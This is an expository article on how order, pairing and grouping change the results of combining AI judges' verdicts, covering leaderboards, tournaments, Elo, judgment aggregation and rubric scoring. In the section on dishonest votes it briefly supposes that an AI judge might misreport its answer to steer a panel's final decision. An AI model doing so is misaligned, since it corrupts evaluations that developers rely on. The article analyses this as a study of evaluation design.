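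They ranked 20 chatbots 20 times, using a different one as the baseline each time. Only 20 percent of the chatbots held the same position in every ranking. On average, two rankings agreed on the positions of 61 percent of the chatbots. The underlying inconsistencies were mild. For example, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their comparisons with each other, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68 percent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, GPT-4-Turbo should also beat Claude 3 Opus 68 percent of the time, but it did so 72 percent of the time. A gap of this size can swap two neighbours in a ranking but is unlikely to move a weak chatbot to the top. Cycles in the overall win rates appeared only when the researchers used a single comparison with randomly placed answers, and even then they were rare.

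Xu and colleagues recommend a round robin, in which every chatbot meets every other, followed by a Bradley–Terry fit. With 20 chatbots this takes 190 pairings, ten times the 19 needed when each chatbot meets only a fixed baseline. The gain in accuracy was modest. With a correction for answer length, the round robin raised the Kendall correlation with Arena's human ranking from 82.1 to 86.3 percent, which means that 13 of the 190 pairs were in the opposite order from Arena's, compared with 17 under the fixed baseline.

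A variant called SWIM compares a new chatbot with only about log₂ *M* of the *M* chatbots already ranked, choosing opponents close to its estimated strength. Its rankings matched Arena's almost as well as the full round robin's did. But with SWIM, the order in which chatbots join affects which pairs the judge compares.

Comparing every chatbot with every other removes the dependence on a single baseline, but the ranking still depends on which chatbots are included. If every pair is compared the same number of times, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks chatbots by their total wins. Adding a weak chatbot can therefore reverse the order of two others, as it can under the Borda count.

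### Running champions

Often a developer needs only one winner, such as the best of several answers to the same prompt. The simplest method is to compare each new answer with the current winner and keep whichever is preferred. This takes *n* − 1 comparisons for *n* answers, and the developer doesn't need to know in advance how many answers there will be. The method is the same as the one-at-a-time vote, so any cycle gives later answers an advantage.

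Random errors have a similar effect even without a cycle in the true preferences. Suppose one of eight answers is best, and the judge correctly prefers it to any rival 80 percent of the time. Its chance of winning is 0.8 if it enters last and needs only one correct verdict, but 0.21 if it enters first and needs seven in a row. Averaged over random entry orders, its chance is 0.42. A knockout bracket also takes seven comparisons, but every entrant needs exactly three wins, so the best answer has a 0.51 chance wherever it starts.

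AI agents that write machine-learning programs use running champions because the programs arrive one after another. Normally, the agent runs each program to measure its performance, which can take hours. Lee and colleagues replaced most of these runs with ForeCritic, a judge trained on the results of real runs. It picks the better of two programs 79.4 percent of the time. With ForeCritic, the AIDE agent's average time per task fell from 3,164 to 725 seconds, and its average score barely changed, from 0.600 to 0.599. With another fast judge that was right only 56 percent of the time, the score fell to 0.499. These averages come from one run on each of ten tasks, so they are only a rough guide.

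In a second agent, ML-Master, the order of comparisons also affects the scores that guide the search. Each new program's reward is its estimated probability of beating the current champion. An early program might get 0.7 against a weak champion, while a better program gets 0.5 later against a strong one. The agent also writes new programs by revising promising older ones, so a mistaken judgment changes which programs it writes next.

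### Knockout brackets

A knockout bracket takes the same *n* − 1 comparisons as a running champion but can run many of them at once. Its result depends on which answers the draw pairs together. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) tests a random draw with judges that reason at length before choosing between two answers. Given eight answers to a math problem, the larger judge picked a correct one 90.0 percent of the time with a bracket and 90.3 percent with Elo ratings based on a wider set of pairings. A full round robin of eight answers takes 28 comparisons, four times as many as the bracket. Repeating each comparison eight times and taking the majority raised accuracy to 90.4 percent for the bracket and 90.5 percent for Elo.

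The bracket's random draw therefore had little effect on accuracy on these problems. But the test counts any correct answer as a success, so two draws that select different correct answers get the same score. This makes accuracy a poor measure of how often the draw changes the selected answer. The draw matters more when the answers differ in quality and none is simply correct, as with essays or travel plans.

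When the number of answers is not a power of two, some advance without a match. Sandan, Dinh and Niehues (2025), in *Knockout LLM Assessment*, draw new random pairs in each round and let any leftover answer advance. With five answers, one could skip the first two rounds and win the tournament with a single victory, while another would need three.

Their method also uses the tournament to grade answers. The judge scores both answers in every match, and each answer's grade is its average score. An answer that loses its first match is therefore graded on that match alone, against one randomly chosen rival. Across exam answers and translations, the average correlation with experts' grades rose from 0.405 when the judge graded answers separately to 0.475 when it used the tournament with each pair shown in both orders. But for translations graded by the largest model, the correlation fell from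 0.397 to 0.268. Seeing a rival answer can help or distract a judge, and the draw determines which rival it sees.

Scoring every answer separately with a reward model avoids the draw. It takes *n* scores, and the highest one wins in any order. But it may be less accurate than comparing answers in pairs. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, trained pairwise and separate-scoring models and tested them on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences. With Gemma-2-9B as the base model, the pairwise model was right 87.8 percent of the time and the separate-scoring model 85.5 percent. The difference was similar with Qwen2.5-7B. With the smaller Gemma-2-2B, however, separate scoring was more accurate, at 72.5 percent to 70.7 percent.

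### Tournaments that produce training rewards

In one common form of reinforcement learning, a model produces several attempts at the same task, and training makes the better ones more likely. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, rank the attempts in a tournament. They found that scoring each attempt separately gave too little guidance on open-ended tasks such as travel planning. As the model improved, its attempts received nearly the same score, for example between 0.8 and 0.9. Repeated scores of one attempt varied about as much as the scores of different attempts.

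ArenaRL converts each attempt's rank into a reward, from 1 for first place to 0 for last, in equal steps. Training then makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. A bad tournament draw can cause training to make a good attempt less likely. With eight attempts, the second best should earn 6/7. If it meets the best in the first round and loses, it can finish no higher than fifth and earns at most 3/7. That is below the average of 1/2, so training makes it less likely.

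To prevent such early meetings, the researchers seed the bracket. They generate one attempt, called the anchor, by always choosing the most probable next word. The judge compares the other seven attempts with the anchor, and the results determine the seeds. The top seed meets the bottom seed in the first round, and so on. Seeding takes seven comparisons, and the bracket takes another seven.

They tested this design against four others by training a model with each. The last column gives the share of travel-planning tasks on which the trained model's output beat a reference answer, excluding ties.

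| Tournament | Comparisons for eight attempts | Where the starting order or grouping enters | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with an anchor | 7 | Choice of anchor | 27.8% |
| Swiss system: attempts with equal records meet | 12 | First-round draw | 28.3% |
| Double elimination: out after two losses | 14 | Draw | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | Choice of anchor | 32.5% |
| Round robin | 28 | None | 32.9% |

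The model's win rate was 16.4 percent before this training. The judge evaluated each pair in both orders, so each comparison required two calls.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the seeded knockout is nearly as good as the round robin with half as many comparisons. The results are consistent with this, but the test contained only 250 tasks, which gives each win rate a standard error of about three percentage points. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of seeding, because the randomly drawn tournament is double elimination and so differs from the seeded knockout in format as well as draw. Seeding is also path-dependent, since the anchor is a fixed baseline like AlpacaEval's and a different anchor could produce different seeds.

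### Sorting a long list

Sorting algorithms can rank a whole list of search results without comparing every pair, because they assume that if a beats b and b beats c, then a beats c. *LLM-RankFusion* (Zeng, Tendolkar and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when an AI judge breaks this assumption. For each of 43 search queries, language models ranked 100 passages by comparing two at a time. If swapping the order of the two passages changed the verdict, the researchers counted the pair as a tie.

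They used two standard sorting algorithms, Bubblesort and Heapsort. Bubblesort passes through the list repeatedly, comparing neighbours and swapping them if the lower-placed one is better. Heapsort arranges the items in a tree so that each beats the ones directly below it, then repeatedly removes the top item and repairs the tree. Bubblesort needed about 3,574 comparisons on average and Heapsort about 973, while comparing every pair would take 4,950.

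With a consistent judge and no ties, both algorithms return the same ranking from any starting order. To see how badly an AI judge could do, Zeng and colleagues ranked the passages by comparing all pairs, then reversed that ranking to make a "hard list" with the best passages at the bottom. The table compares results from the hard list with results from the normal starting order, which comes from a keyword search. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how well the top ten results capture the most relevant passages.

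| Judge | Bubblesort, normal start | Bubblesort, hard list | Heapsort, normal start | Heapsort, hard list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 72.0 | 39.6 | 73.5 | 72.7 |
| Llama-3-70B | 72.4 | 36.0 | 73.7 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 65.4 | 12.6 | 68.5 | 65.4 |

Bubblesort does badly because a passage at the bottom can rise only by beating each neighbour in turn. Suppose the judge prefers a to c but rates b as tied with both. If the list starts as c, b, a, both pairs of neighbours are ties, so nothing moves and the algorithm stops with c first, without ever comparing it with a. In Heapsort, a passage can move up many places after a few comparisons, so a single tie is less likely to stop it. But the hard list was specific to Bubblesort, and another starting order might be hard for Heapsort.

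Ties probably caused more of the trouble than cycles did. Among the 161,700 groups of three in a list of 100 passages, GPT-4 produced an average of about 79 true cycles per query, compared with 3,695 groups like the one in the example, with two ties and one preference. Rankings became more stable when the researchers removed the ties by averaging the judge's probabilities over both positions and adding an example to the prompt showing that position should not matter. They compared rankings produced from different starting orders. With Bubblesort, the share of passage pairs that two such rankings put in opposite order fell from 41 to 13 percent for Llama-3-8B, and from 33 to 23 percent for GPT-4.

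The final remedy combines the Bubblesort and Heapsort rankings with a Borda count. For GPT-4, combined rankings from different starting orders disagreed on 17 percent of pairs, compared with 14 percent for Heapsort alone. Heapsort alone was therefore more stable, and it required less computation because the combination runs both algorithms. The combined ranking scored slightly higher on relevance, at 75.0 to 74.8.

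### Running Elo ratings

Brackets and sorting algorithms use each verdict to choose the next comparison. The Elo system can instead take any stream of verdicts and update the ratings after each one. If models A and B have ratings *R*_A and *R*_B, A's new rating after a comparison is

$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A), \qquad E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Here *S*_A is 1 if A wins and 0 if it loses, *E*_A is A's predicted chance of winning, and *K* is the largest possible adjustment. As in the earlier Elo example, if both models start at 1,400 and *K* is 32, A ends at about 1,398.5 after a win then a loss, and about 1,401.5 after a loss then a win.

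Three points hardly matter, but the effect grows if wins and losses come in runs. If A wins ten comparisons and then loses ten, it finishes about 130 points behind B, and the formula gives B a 68 percent chance of winning the next comparison. If A loses ten and then wins ten, it finishes about 130 points ahead. A joint Bradley–Terry fit rates the two models as equal in every case, because each has won half of the comparisons.

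Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Elo Uncovered*, studied how the order of comparisons affects language models' Elo ratings. They simulated 1,000 comparisons between two models, shuffled the results into different orders and recalculated the ratings for each order, starting both models at 1,400. The ratings were stable if one model won at least 60 percent of the time. If the models were nearly equal, a single order could put the weaker one ahead, especially with a large *K*. Human judgments of real models showed the same pattern. The ratings reliably separated two Flan models with a 64–36 split, but for two Dolly models with a 51–49 split, the ratings depended on the order and on *K*.

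The researchers recommend averaging the ratings over at least 100 random orders, which takes almost no extra work because it reuses recorded verdicts. But another of their simulations shows that the average still depends on *K*. In it, model A beat B with probability 0.51, B beat C with probability 0.75, and A and C were never compared. On the Elo scale, a 51 percent win rate corresponds to a lead of about 7 points.

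| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| *K* = 16, one order | B ahead of A by 41 points |
| *K* = 16, average of 100 orders | A ahead of B by 7 points |
| *K* = 1, average of 100 orders | B ahead of A by 20 points |

With *K* at 1, each comparison changes the ratings so little that they are still far from settled after the last comparison. B has gained points by beating C, and A has not yet caught up through its matches with B. Averaging over orders cannot correct this, because it happens in every order.

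Arena's move to Bradley–Terry removed both sources of variation, because the model is fitted to all the comparisons at once and needs neither an order nor a value for *K*. However, a score labelled "Elo" may still come from either sequential Elo updates or a Bradley–Terry fit. Xu and colleagues, for example, fit a Bradley–Terry model and then convert its strengths to the Elo scale.

The distinction also matters in training. In one experiment, *Reward Reasoning Model* compares each of eight answers to a prompt with four randomly chosen others and uses the resulting Elo ratings as rewards. If a developer calculates such ratings one comparison at a time, the order of the comparisons can change which answers the training favours. Fitting the same 32 comparisons jointly would avoid this with almost no extra computation.

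### What a joint fit hides

A joint fit still reduces each model to one number, and it can do so even when no set of numbers describes the verdicts well. Let *w*_ij be the number of times model *i* beat model *j*, and *n*_ij the number of times the judge compared them. The best-fitting strengths satisfy, for every model *i*,

$$\sum_j w_{ij} = \sum_j n_{ij}\, P(i \text{ beats } j)$$

The fit matches each model's total number of wins but not its record against each opponent, so three models in a balanced cycle get equal scores, just as three evenly matched models do. A user who sees three equal scores cannot tell whether the models are interchangeable or whether the best choice depends on which other model it is compared with.

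The problem is worse when some pairs are compared more often than others. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each in two thirds of their comparisons. The table shows what happens to the leaderboard if one of these pairs is never compared.

| Missing pair | Ranking from the joint fit | Prediction for the missing pair | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and c | a, b, c | a beats c 80% of the time | 33% |
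| a and b | b, c, a | b beats a 80% of the time | 33% |
| b and c | c, a, b | c beats b 80% of the time | 33% |

Each model comes first in one of the three cases. Whoever decides which pairs the judge sees can pick the winner without changing any verdict, much like someone who sets the order of a committee's votes. Showing a pair less often can have the same effect as leaving it out. If a and c meet one tenth as often as the other pairs, a still comes first, and the fit predicts that c will beat a 26 percent of the time, when the actual rate is 67 percent. Collecting more votes in the same proportions only makes the misleading ranking look more certain.

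If the verdicts do follow the Bradley–Terry model, uneven sampling is much less serious, because it makes some strength estimates less certain without pushing them in a particular direction. The danger arises when sampling is uneven and the verdicts contain cycles, and efficient matchmaking tends to combine the two. Methods such as SWIM concentrate comparisons on models of similar strength, where Xu and colleagues found the most cycles with GPT-4-Turbo.

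A leaderboard's operators can check for the problem by publishing the observed win rate for each pair next to the rate the fit predicts. They can also refit the data with equal weight on every pair and see whether the ranking changes. Neither check works for two models that have never been compared directly, so the operators first have to collect some comparisons between every two models whose order matters.

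## Deciding connected questions one at a time

Reviewers often judge a single output by answering several yes-or-no questions about it, and the answers to some questions can settle others. Suppose three judges have to decide whether to block a chatbot's answer about a chemical process. They consider three propositions:

- P: the answer gives working detail.
- Q: the detail is hazardous.
- R: the developer should block the answer.

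The developer's policy makes R true exactly when P and Q are both true, and every judge follows it. Judge 3, for example, thinks the detail is hazardous but too incomplete to work.

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority's answers break the policy even though each judge's answers fit it. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described the same pattern in courts in 1986. It became known as the doctrinal paradox and led to the field of judgment aggregation, which studies how groups can combine their members' answers to connected questions.

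A panel can avoid contradicting itself by taking the questions in turn and letting earlier decisions constrain later ones. If it votes on P and then on Q, it accepts both, so the policy requires it to block the answer. If it votes first on R, whether to block, it decides not to. It then accepts P and must reject Q, because accepting both would require blocking. *Sequential aggregation of judgments* (Peleg and Zamir, 2017) works through the possible orders for this pattern of votes.

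| Order | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R or Q, P, R | yes | yes | yes (forced) |
| P, R, Q or R, P, Q | yes | no (forced) | no |
| Q, R, P or R, Q, P | no (forced) | yes | no |

In every order, the last question gets the opposite of the majority's answer. The order therefore affects the panel's stated reasons as well as its decision. In the second row, the panel records the detail as harmless, although two of the three judges consider it hazardous. A developer who later trained a hazard detector on these records would be using an answer that most of the panel rejected.

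### List's model

*A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List, 2002) gives a general account of such sequences. It starts with an agenda, a list of propositions that includes the negation of each one. The decision-maker, who may be a person or a group, has an initial disposition towards each proposition, which is the verdict they would give if they considered that proposition in isolation. For a panel, this can be the result of a majority vote on the proposition. A decision path is the order in which the propositions come up.

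The panel then applies a rule that List calls priority to the past. At each step it compares the new proposition with everything it has already accepted:

1. If the accepted propositions imply the new one, the panel accepts it.
2. If they imply its negation, the panel accepts the negation.
3. If they imply neither, the panel follows its initial disposition.

The first two steps apply regardless of the panel's disposition. In the third step, declining to accept a proposition does not mean accepting its negation, which the panel considers separately at its own place on the path. The final set of accepted propositions is always consistent, because the panel never accepts anything that conflicts with an earlier decision.

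Path dependence is strong if one order leads the panel to accept a proposition and another leads it to accept the negation. It is weak if two orders merely produce different sets of accepted propositions, for instance because one leaves a question open. The safety panel's path dependence is strong, since some orders lead it to block the answer and others lead it not to block it.

Priority to the past can even commit a group to something that every member opposes. In List's example, three members of a government agree that raising spending on education, health and defence together would require a tax increase. Each member wants to raise spending on a different two of the three, and all oppose higher taxes. If they vote on taxes first, they rule out an increase, approve the first two spending proposals and have to reject the third. If they vote on spending first, they approve all three proposals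 by two votes to one and have to raise taxes.

### When the order matters

According to List's first theorem, strong path dependence occurs exactly when the propositions that the decision-maker is initially disposed to accept cannot all be true together. In that case, some of these propositions are consistent with one another but together rule out another proposition in the set. The decision-maker accepts that proposition if it comes first and rejects it if it comes after the ones that rule it out. Conversely, if two orders lead to opposite conclusions, each conclusion follows from propositions that the decision-maker was disposed to accept, so those propositions conflict.

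The theorem applies to a single AI judge as well as to a panel, and individual AI judges do contradict themselves. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, asked models to check claims against evidence, with "conflicting" as one of the permitted verdicts. On 150 claims whose evidence the dataset labels as conflicting, four individual judges declared the claim supported or refuted 21.3 to 48.0 percent of the time. Two judges were also asked, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence pointed both ways, and they recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the cases where they had wrongly picked a side. If a procedure made such a judge's first answer binding, the final verdict would depend on which question came first.

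One remedy is to decide in advance which judgments take priority. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents, has an AI judge report both an overall verdict and findings on individual rules. The software then changes the overall verdict to a fail if any finding is a fail, and to a pass if every finding is a pass. This makes the report consistent, but the findings may still be wrong.

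Consistent dispositions rule out strong path dependence but can leave the weak kind. Suppose five judges require four votes to accept any proposition. Three accept P, Q and R, one accepts only P, and one accepts only Q. P and Q each get four votes, R gets three and its negation gets two. If the panel starts with P and Q, it accepts both, and because together they imply R, it has to block the answer. If it starts with R and its negation, it accepts neither, then accepts P and Q and finishes without a decision on blocking. List proves that a panel has only weak path dependence exactly when its initial dispositions are consistent but leave out something that they imply.

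A single judge could in principle avoid both kinds by reasoning carefully. A panel cannot rely on its members' care, because three perfectly consistent judges produced the doctrinal paradox. List's main negative result is that no voting rule guarantees an order-independent outcome for every combination of consistent individual answers if it

- gives every judge equal weight,
- applies the same rule to each proposition, using only the votes on that proposition, and
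- always leads to a verdict on every question.

In the proof, any proposition could come first on the path, so if order never matters, the final verdict on each proposition must match the vote on it alone. The separate votes must therefore be consistent with each other, and the safety panel is a case where they cannot be. P, Q and "not R" each have two supporters out of three, so a rule that gives judges equal weight and treats propositions alike must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them breaks the policy, and so does rejecting them, because that means accepting R while denying P and Q.

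For larger odd panels, adding equal numbers of judges who answer yes to everything and no to everything keeps the three totals equal. An even panel can split equally between R and its negation, in which case the rule has to accept both or neither. The result resembles Arrow's theorem, with connected propositions in place of rankings.

### How large a majority is enough

Under the quota rules in Dietrich and List's *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* (2007), a panel of *n* judges accepts a proposition *p* if at least *m*ₚ of them accept it, and this threshold can differ between propositions. A sequential quota rule applies the thresholds to one proposition at a time, in an order called a path, and earlier decisions bind later ones.

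Whether the separate votes can contradict one another depends on the agenda's minimal inconsistent sets. These are sets of propositions that cannot all be true, but that become consistent if any one of them is removed. For the safety panel, the largest is {P, Q, not R}. A quota rule never produces a contradiction exactly when every minimal inconsistent set *Z*, with |*Z*| members, satisfies

$$\sum_{p \in Z} m_p > n(|Z| - 1)$$

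The condition comes from counting rejections. Each consistent judge must reject at least one member of *Z*, so the *n* judges together cast at least *n* rejections. If the panel accepted every member of *Z*, each member *p* could have at most *n* − *m*ₚ rejections. The inequality makes the sum of these maximums smaller than *n*, so the panel cannot accept every member of *Z*.

If every proposition has the same threshold *m*, and the largest minimal inconsistent set has *z* members, the condition becomes *m* > *n* − *n*/*z*. The safety panel has *z* = 3, so its threshold must exceed two thirds of the votes. If an output must meet all *k* criteria to pass a checklist, then *z* = *k* + 1, because meeting every criterion is incompatible with failing overall.

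| Judges | Votes needed with two criteria | Votes needed with ten criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 9 | 7 | 9 |
| 21 | 15 | 20 |

A long checklist therefore requires a small panel to be unanimous or close to it. The same formula covers majority cycles, because the preferences that make up a cycle also form a minimal inconsistent set. With *k* options, a threshold above (*k* − 1)/*k* of the votes rules out every cycle.

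These thresholds prevent two orders from giving opposite verdicts, but one order may still leave open a question that another settles, as with the five judges above. Dietrich and List show that if the threshold is uniform and the agenda has *z* above 2, only unanimity also removes this weaker path dependence.

Another option is to set different thresholds for different propositions, but this favors one side. If the safety panel must answer every question, only one set of thresholds meets the conditions. Accepting P, Q or R takes all the judges, and rejecting any of them takes only one. Any single judge can then clear an answer that everyone else wants to block. Which side is favored depends on the policy's logical form. If the policy instead required blocking whenever P or Q is true, the thresholds would be reversed and any single judge could block an answer.

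### Why a fixed order still invites dishonest votes

Choosing the order in advance stops anyone from manipulating it, but a judge may still gain by misreporting an opinion. Peleg and Zamir point out that judge 3 can gain this way when the panel decides P, then Q, then R. If judge 3 votes honestly, the panel blocks the answer, an outcome judge 3 opposes. But by falsely denying that the detail is hazardous, judge 3 makes Q fail by two votes to one, and the panel then cannot block the answer.

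A rule is strategy-proof if no judge can get a result they prefer by misreporting. Dietrich and List show that, for sequential quota rules, strategy-proofness is essentially the same as path independence. The equivalence requires a technical condition on how the thresholds are stated, and the rule must either settle every question or accept everything its decisions imply. When order makes no difference, the verdict on each proposition depends only on the votes for that proposition, and an extra yes can never turn acceptance into rejection, so a false answer about Q cannot help anyone on R. When order matters, earlier votes can change later verdicts, which gives some judge in some situation a reason to lie.

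Human reviewers who know the policy could clearly vote this way. An AI judge might do so if its training rewarded particular final decisions. Judges have much less opportunity to do this if each answers a single question without knowing how the developer will use the answer, although the rule remains path-dependent.

### Ways out and their costs

The most common way to avoid this problem is to have the panel vote on the premises, P and Q, and let the policy determine R. This gives the developer a decision with reasons that support it, but it can overrule most of the judges on R. It also requires agreement on which questions are premises.

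The opposite approach is to vote only on R. The decision then matches the majority's view, but the panel has no agreed explanation for it. The safety panel would release the answer without saying whether the detail is unworkable or harmless. If a developer later asked it both questions, the panel would answer that the detail is workable and hazardous.

The two procedures also lead to different mistakes. Suppose each judge is right 80 percent of the time about P and 80 percent about Q, with all errors independent. The table shows how often a three-judge panel makes the correct decision.

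| Truth | Premises first | Vote on R only |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q both true, so the panel should block | 80.3% | 70.5% |
| Only one of them true | 90.7% | 93.1% |
| Neither true | 98.9% | 99.5% |

Deciding the premises first catches more dangerous answers but also raises a few more false alarms. The gap of nearly ten points in the first row equals the share of cases in which the doctrinal paradox arises. A developer who cares most about avoiding missed hazards therefore has a reason to decide the premises first under a policy of this form. The advantage depends on the judges making separate mistakes, so it disappears if they always err together.

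A supermajority rule avoids contradictory verdicts without ranking the questions, but it can leave questions undecided. With three judges, the safety panel would need unanimity and would decide nothing about P, Q or R. The developer would then need a default of either blocking or releasing undecided answers, and any single judge who favored the default outcome could effectively force it by withholding agreement.

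Distance-based rules decide all the questions together. They choose the consistent set of answers closest to the judges' answers. One way to measure closeness is to count disagreements.

| Consistent answers (P, Q, R) | Disagreements if all questions count equally | Disagreements if R counts double |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 4 | 6 |
| yes, no, no | 4 | 5 |
| no, yes, no | 4 | 5 |
| no, no, no | 5 | 6 |

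With equal weights, three sets tie, and only one of them blocks the answer. Doubling R's weight rules out blocking, while counting only P and Q makes blocking the only choice. So the rule removes the dependence on order, but the developer's choice of weights or tie-break can still determine whether the answer is blocked.

It is also open to strategic voting. Suppose the questions count equally and ties favour blocking. Judge 3's honest answers lead the panel to block, but if judge 3 answers no to all three questions, the closest set becomes yes, no, no, and the panel releases the answer. Dietrich and List (2026) prove in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* that when three or more questions constrain one another, no rule can accept every combination of consistent judgments, return consistent results, treat judges equally, stay neutral between competing sets of answers and also be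 immune to misreporting. Their theorem also covers numerical judgments.

Peleg and Zamir instead look for a good reason to use one order. They argue that committees usually have a natural sequence, such as settling whether a contract is valid and whether the defendant broke it before deciding on liability. Their procedure follows the majority on each question unless earlier decisions force an answer. They prove that its verdict on a question depends only on the judges' answers to that question and to the earlier questions relevant to it.

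They derive relevance from the logical links between questions. In the simple definition, one question is relevant to another if an answer to the first directly implies an answer to the second, but this works only for two questions. For longer agendas they need a more complicated relation that covers answers implied by several answers together. The definition takes the order as given, since only earlier questions count as relevant to later ones. It can justify a sensible order, but a different order could still change the result, and judge 3 could still gain by lying.

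List shows that majority voting is consistent if the judges can be lined up so that, on every proposition, all those who accept it stand on one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of judges, the majority then agrees with the middle judge on everything. This could happen if AI judges differed only in strictness. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) reports systematic differences in strictness among three AI judges, with Gemini 3.1 Pro the strictest. But an overall difference in strictness does not guarantee that the judges will line up this way on every output.

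### Rubrics scored criterion by criterion

A rubric is a written list of criteria for judging an output. When a panel votes on each criterion and software works out the overall result, the panel is deciding the premises first, whether or not the designer thought of it that way. The final step varies. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), an output passes only if the judge answers yes to every check. Looram, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *AsymmetryZero*, use a pass mark. Five AI judges vote on each criterion, and the software adds up the weights of the criteria that win a majority:

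$$S = \sum_i w_i \hat{v}_i, \qquad \text{pass if } S \ge \tau$$

Here *w*ᵢ is the weight of criterion *i*, *v̂*ᵢ is 1 if more than half of the judges rate the output as meeting it and 0 otherwise, and τ is the pass mark.

A rubric like this can pass an output that every judge would fail. Suppose it has five criteria worth 20 points each and a pass mark of 80.

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 | Criterion 5 | Score |
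|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes | no | no | 60 |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | yes | yes | no | 60 |
| Judge 3 | no | no | yes | yes | yes | 60 |
| Judge 4 | yes | no | no | yes | yes | 60 |
| Judge 5 | yes | yes | no | no | yes | 60 |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 100 |

The panel gives the output full marks, although each judge's own answers put it 20 points below the pass mark. A panel can also fail an output that every judge would pass. If every yes and no in the table were swapped and the pass mark were 40, each judge would give the output 40 points, but the panel would give it zero.

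Less extreme reversals require much less disagreement. If an output must meet every criterion, a five-judge panel voting on each criterion separately can pass it when two judges reject one criterion and a third judge rejects another. Each criterion gets a majority, but three of the five judges would fail the output. If the same two judges reject both criteria, there is no reversal, because the other three would pass the output. Reversals therefore depend on whether different judges object to different criteria, which average agreement doesn't measure.

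Looram and colleagues provide some evidence on how often votes are close. Their panel of larger models split three to two on an average of 8.9 percent of criteria, and a panel of smaller models did so on 28.7 to 32.4 percent, depending on which model had produced the outputs. Smaller judges may be cheaper, but they create more opportunities for reversals. The benchmark itself offers few opportunities for reversals, however, because its 75 tasks contain only 132 criteria that the AI judges vote on, fewer than two per task. Rubrics with dozens of criteria offer many more combinations.

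Shared errors probably make reversals less common. Judges who make the same mistakes tend to reject the same criteria, so voting by criterion and voting overall will usually give the same result. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared language models with Jev, a fast classifier that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers. When Jev was wrong and most confident, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0 percent of the time, compared with the 50.3 percent expected if their errors were independent.

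No published study appears to count how often the two procedures disagree for AI panels that answer yes or no. Comparing overall pass rates could miss disagreements, because reversals in opposite directions can cancel out. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, compared a fixed rulebook with a panel of four AI judges on the same 378 actions in a simulated crisis exercise. Switching to the panel changed whether 40 of the actions succeeded, but changed the total number of successes by only 8.

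Developers could count the reversals using records they may already have. AsymmetryZero saves every judge's vote on every criterion. From these votes, an analyst can calculate each judge's own score, take the majority of the resulting passes and fails, and compare it with the panel's verdict. Both results use the same votes, so any difference comes from the voting rule.

Asking the judges for a new overall verdict would measure something else, because a judge's overall verdict may conflict with its answers to narrower questions, as Xu's results show. The format of the request can matter too. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) finds that judges are less accurate when they assess several criteria in one request than separately. It also suggests taking three to five votes on each criterion. If those votes are repeated answers from one model in separate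 conversations, no individual judge has a complete set of answers. The analyst then has no natural way to match an answer on the first criterion with one on the second, and would have to collect complete assessments to make the comparison.

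## Grouping evaluators and criteria in layers

Large evaluations usually combine judgments in layers. A developer may average the scores within each team of raters and then average the team scores, or decide on a score for each criterion before calculating a total. This grouping can change the result even when the individual scores stay the same. If three raters give an output 2, 4 and 9, the average is 5. If the first two form a team, their average is 3, and averaging that with the third rater's 9 gives 6, because the third rater now counts as much as the other two together.

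### Rules that give the same result in layers

Marichal (2009), in *Aggregation functions for decision making*, describes three properties that a rule *A* can have.

- Associativity: each group's result can replace the whole group. In symbols, *A*(*x*₁, …, *xₙ*) = *A*(*A*(*x*₁, …, *xₖ*), *A*(*xₖ*₊₁, …, *xₙ*)).
- Decomposability: each group's result can replace the score of every member, so a group of three contributes its result three times.
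- Bisymmetry: in a table of scores, combining each row and then the row results gives the same answer as starting with the columns.

Sums, products, minimums and maximums are associative. A policy that blocks an output whenever any reviewer objects takes the minimum of the reviewers' votes, so the result is the same however the developer groups them.

An average cannot be associative. It should return *x* when every score is *x*, and it should rise when any score rises. If it were also associative, *A*(2, *A*(2, 9)) would equal *A*(*A*(2, 2), 9) = *A*(2, 9). Since changing the second score changes the average, *A*(2, 9) would have to be 9. The same argument applied to *A*(*A*(2, 9), 9) shows that *A*(2, 9) would also have to be 2, which is a contradiction. Minimums and maximums avoid this contradiction because they can stay the same when one score rises.

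Averages can be decomposable, however. In the opening example, counting the team's average of 3 twice and the remaining 9 once gives 5 again. In 1930 Kolmogorov and Nagumo independently proved which averages have this property. If an average treats all scores alike, changes smoothly, rises with every score and returns the common value when all scores agree, it is decomposable exactly when its result *M* satisfies

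$$f(M) = \frac{f(x_1) + f(x_2) + \dots + f(x_n)}{n}$$

for some continuous function *f* that always rises or always falls. In other words, the rule transforms the scores, takes their ordinary average and reverses the transformation. The arithmetic mean uses *f*(*x*) = *x*, the geometric mean uses log *x* and the harmonic mean uses 1/*x*. Aczél showed that bisymmetry picks out the same family, and that dropping equal treatment only adds versions with fixed unequal weights.

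A developer who wants the overall mean therefore needs each team to report its total score and its number of raters, and can then divide the combined total by the combined number of raters. These figures aren't enough to compute the overall median. For that, the teams must report every score or, on a five-point scale, the number of raters who chose each grade.

### A majority of majorities

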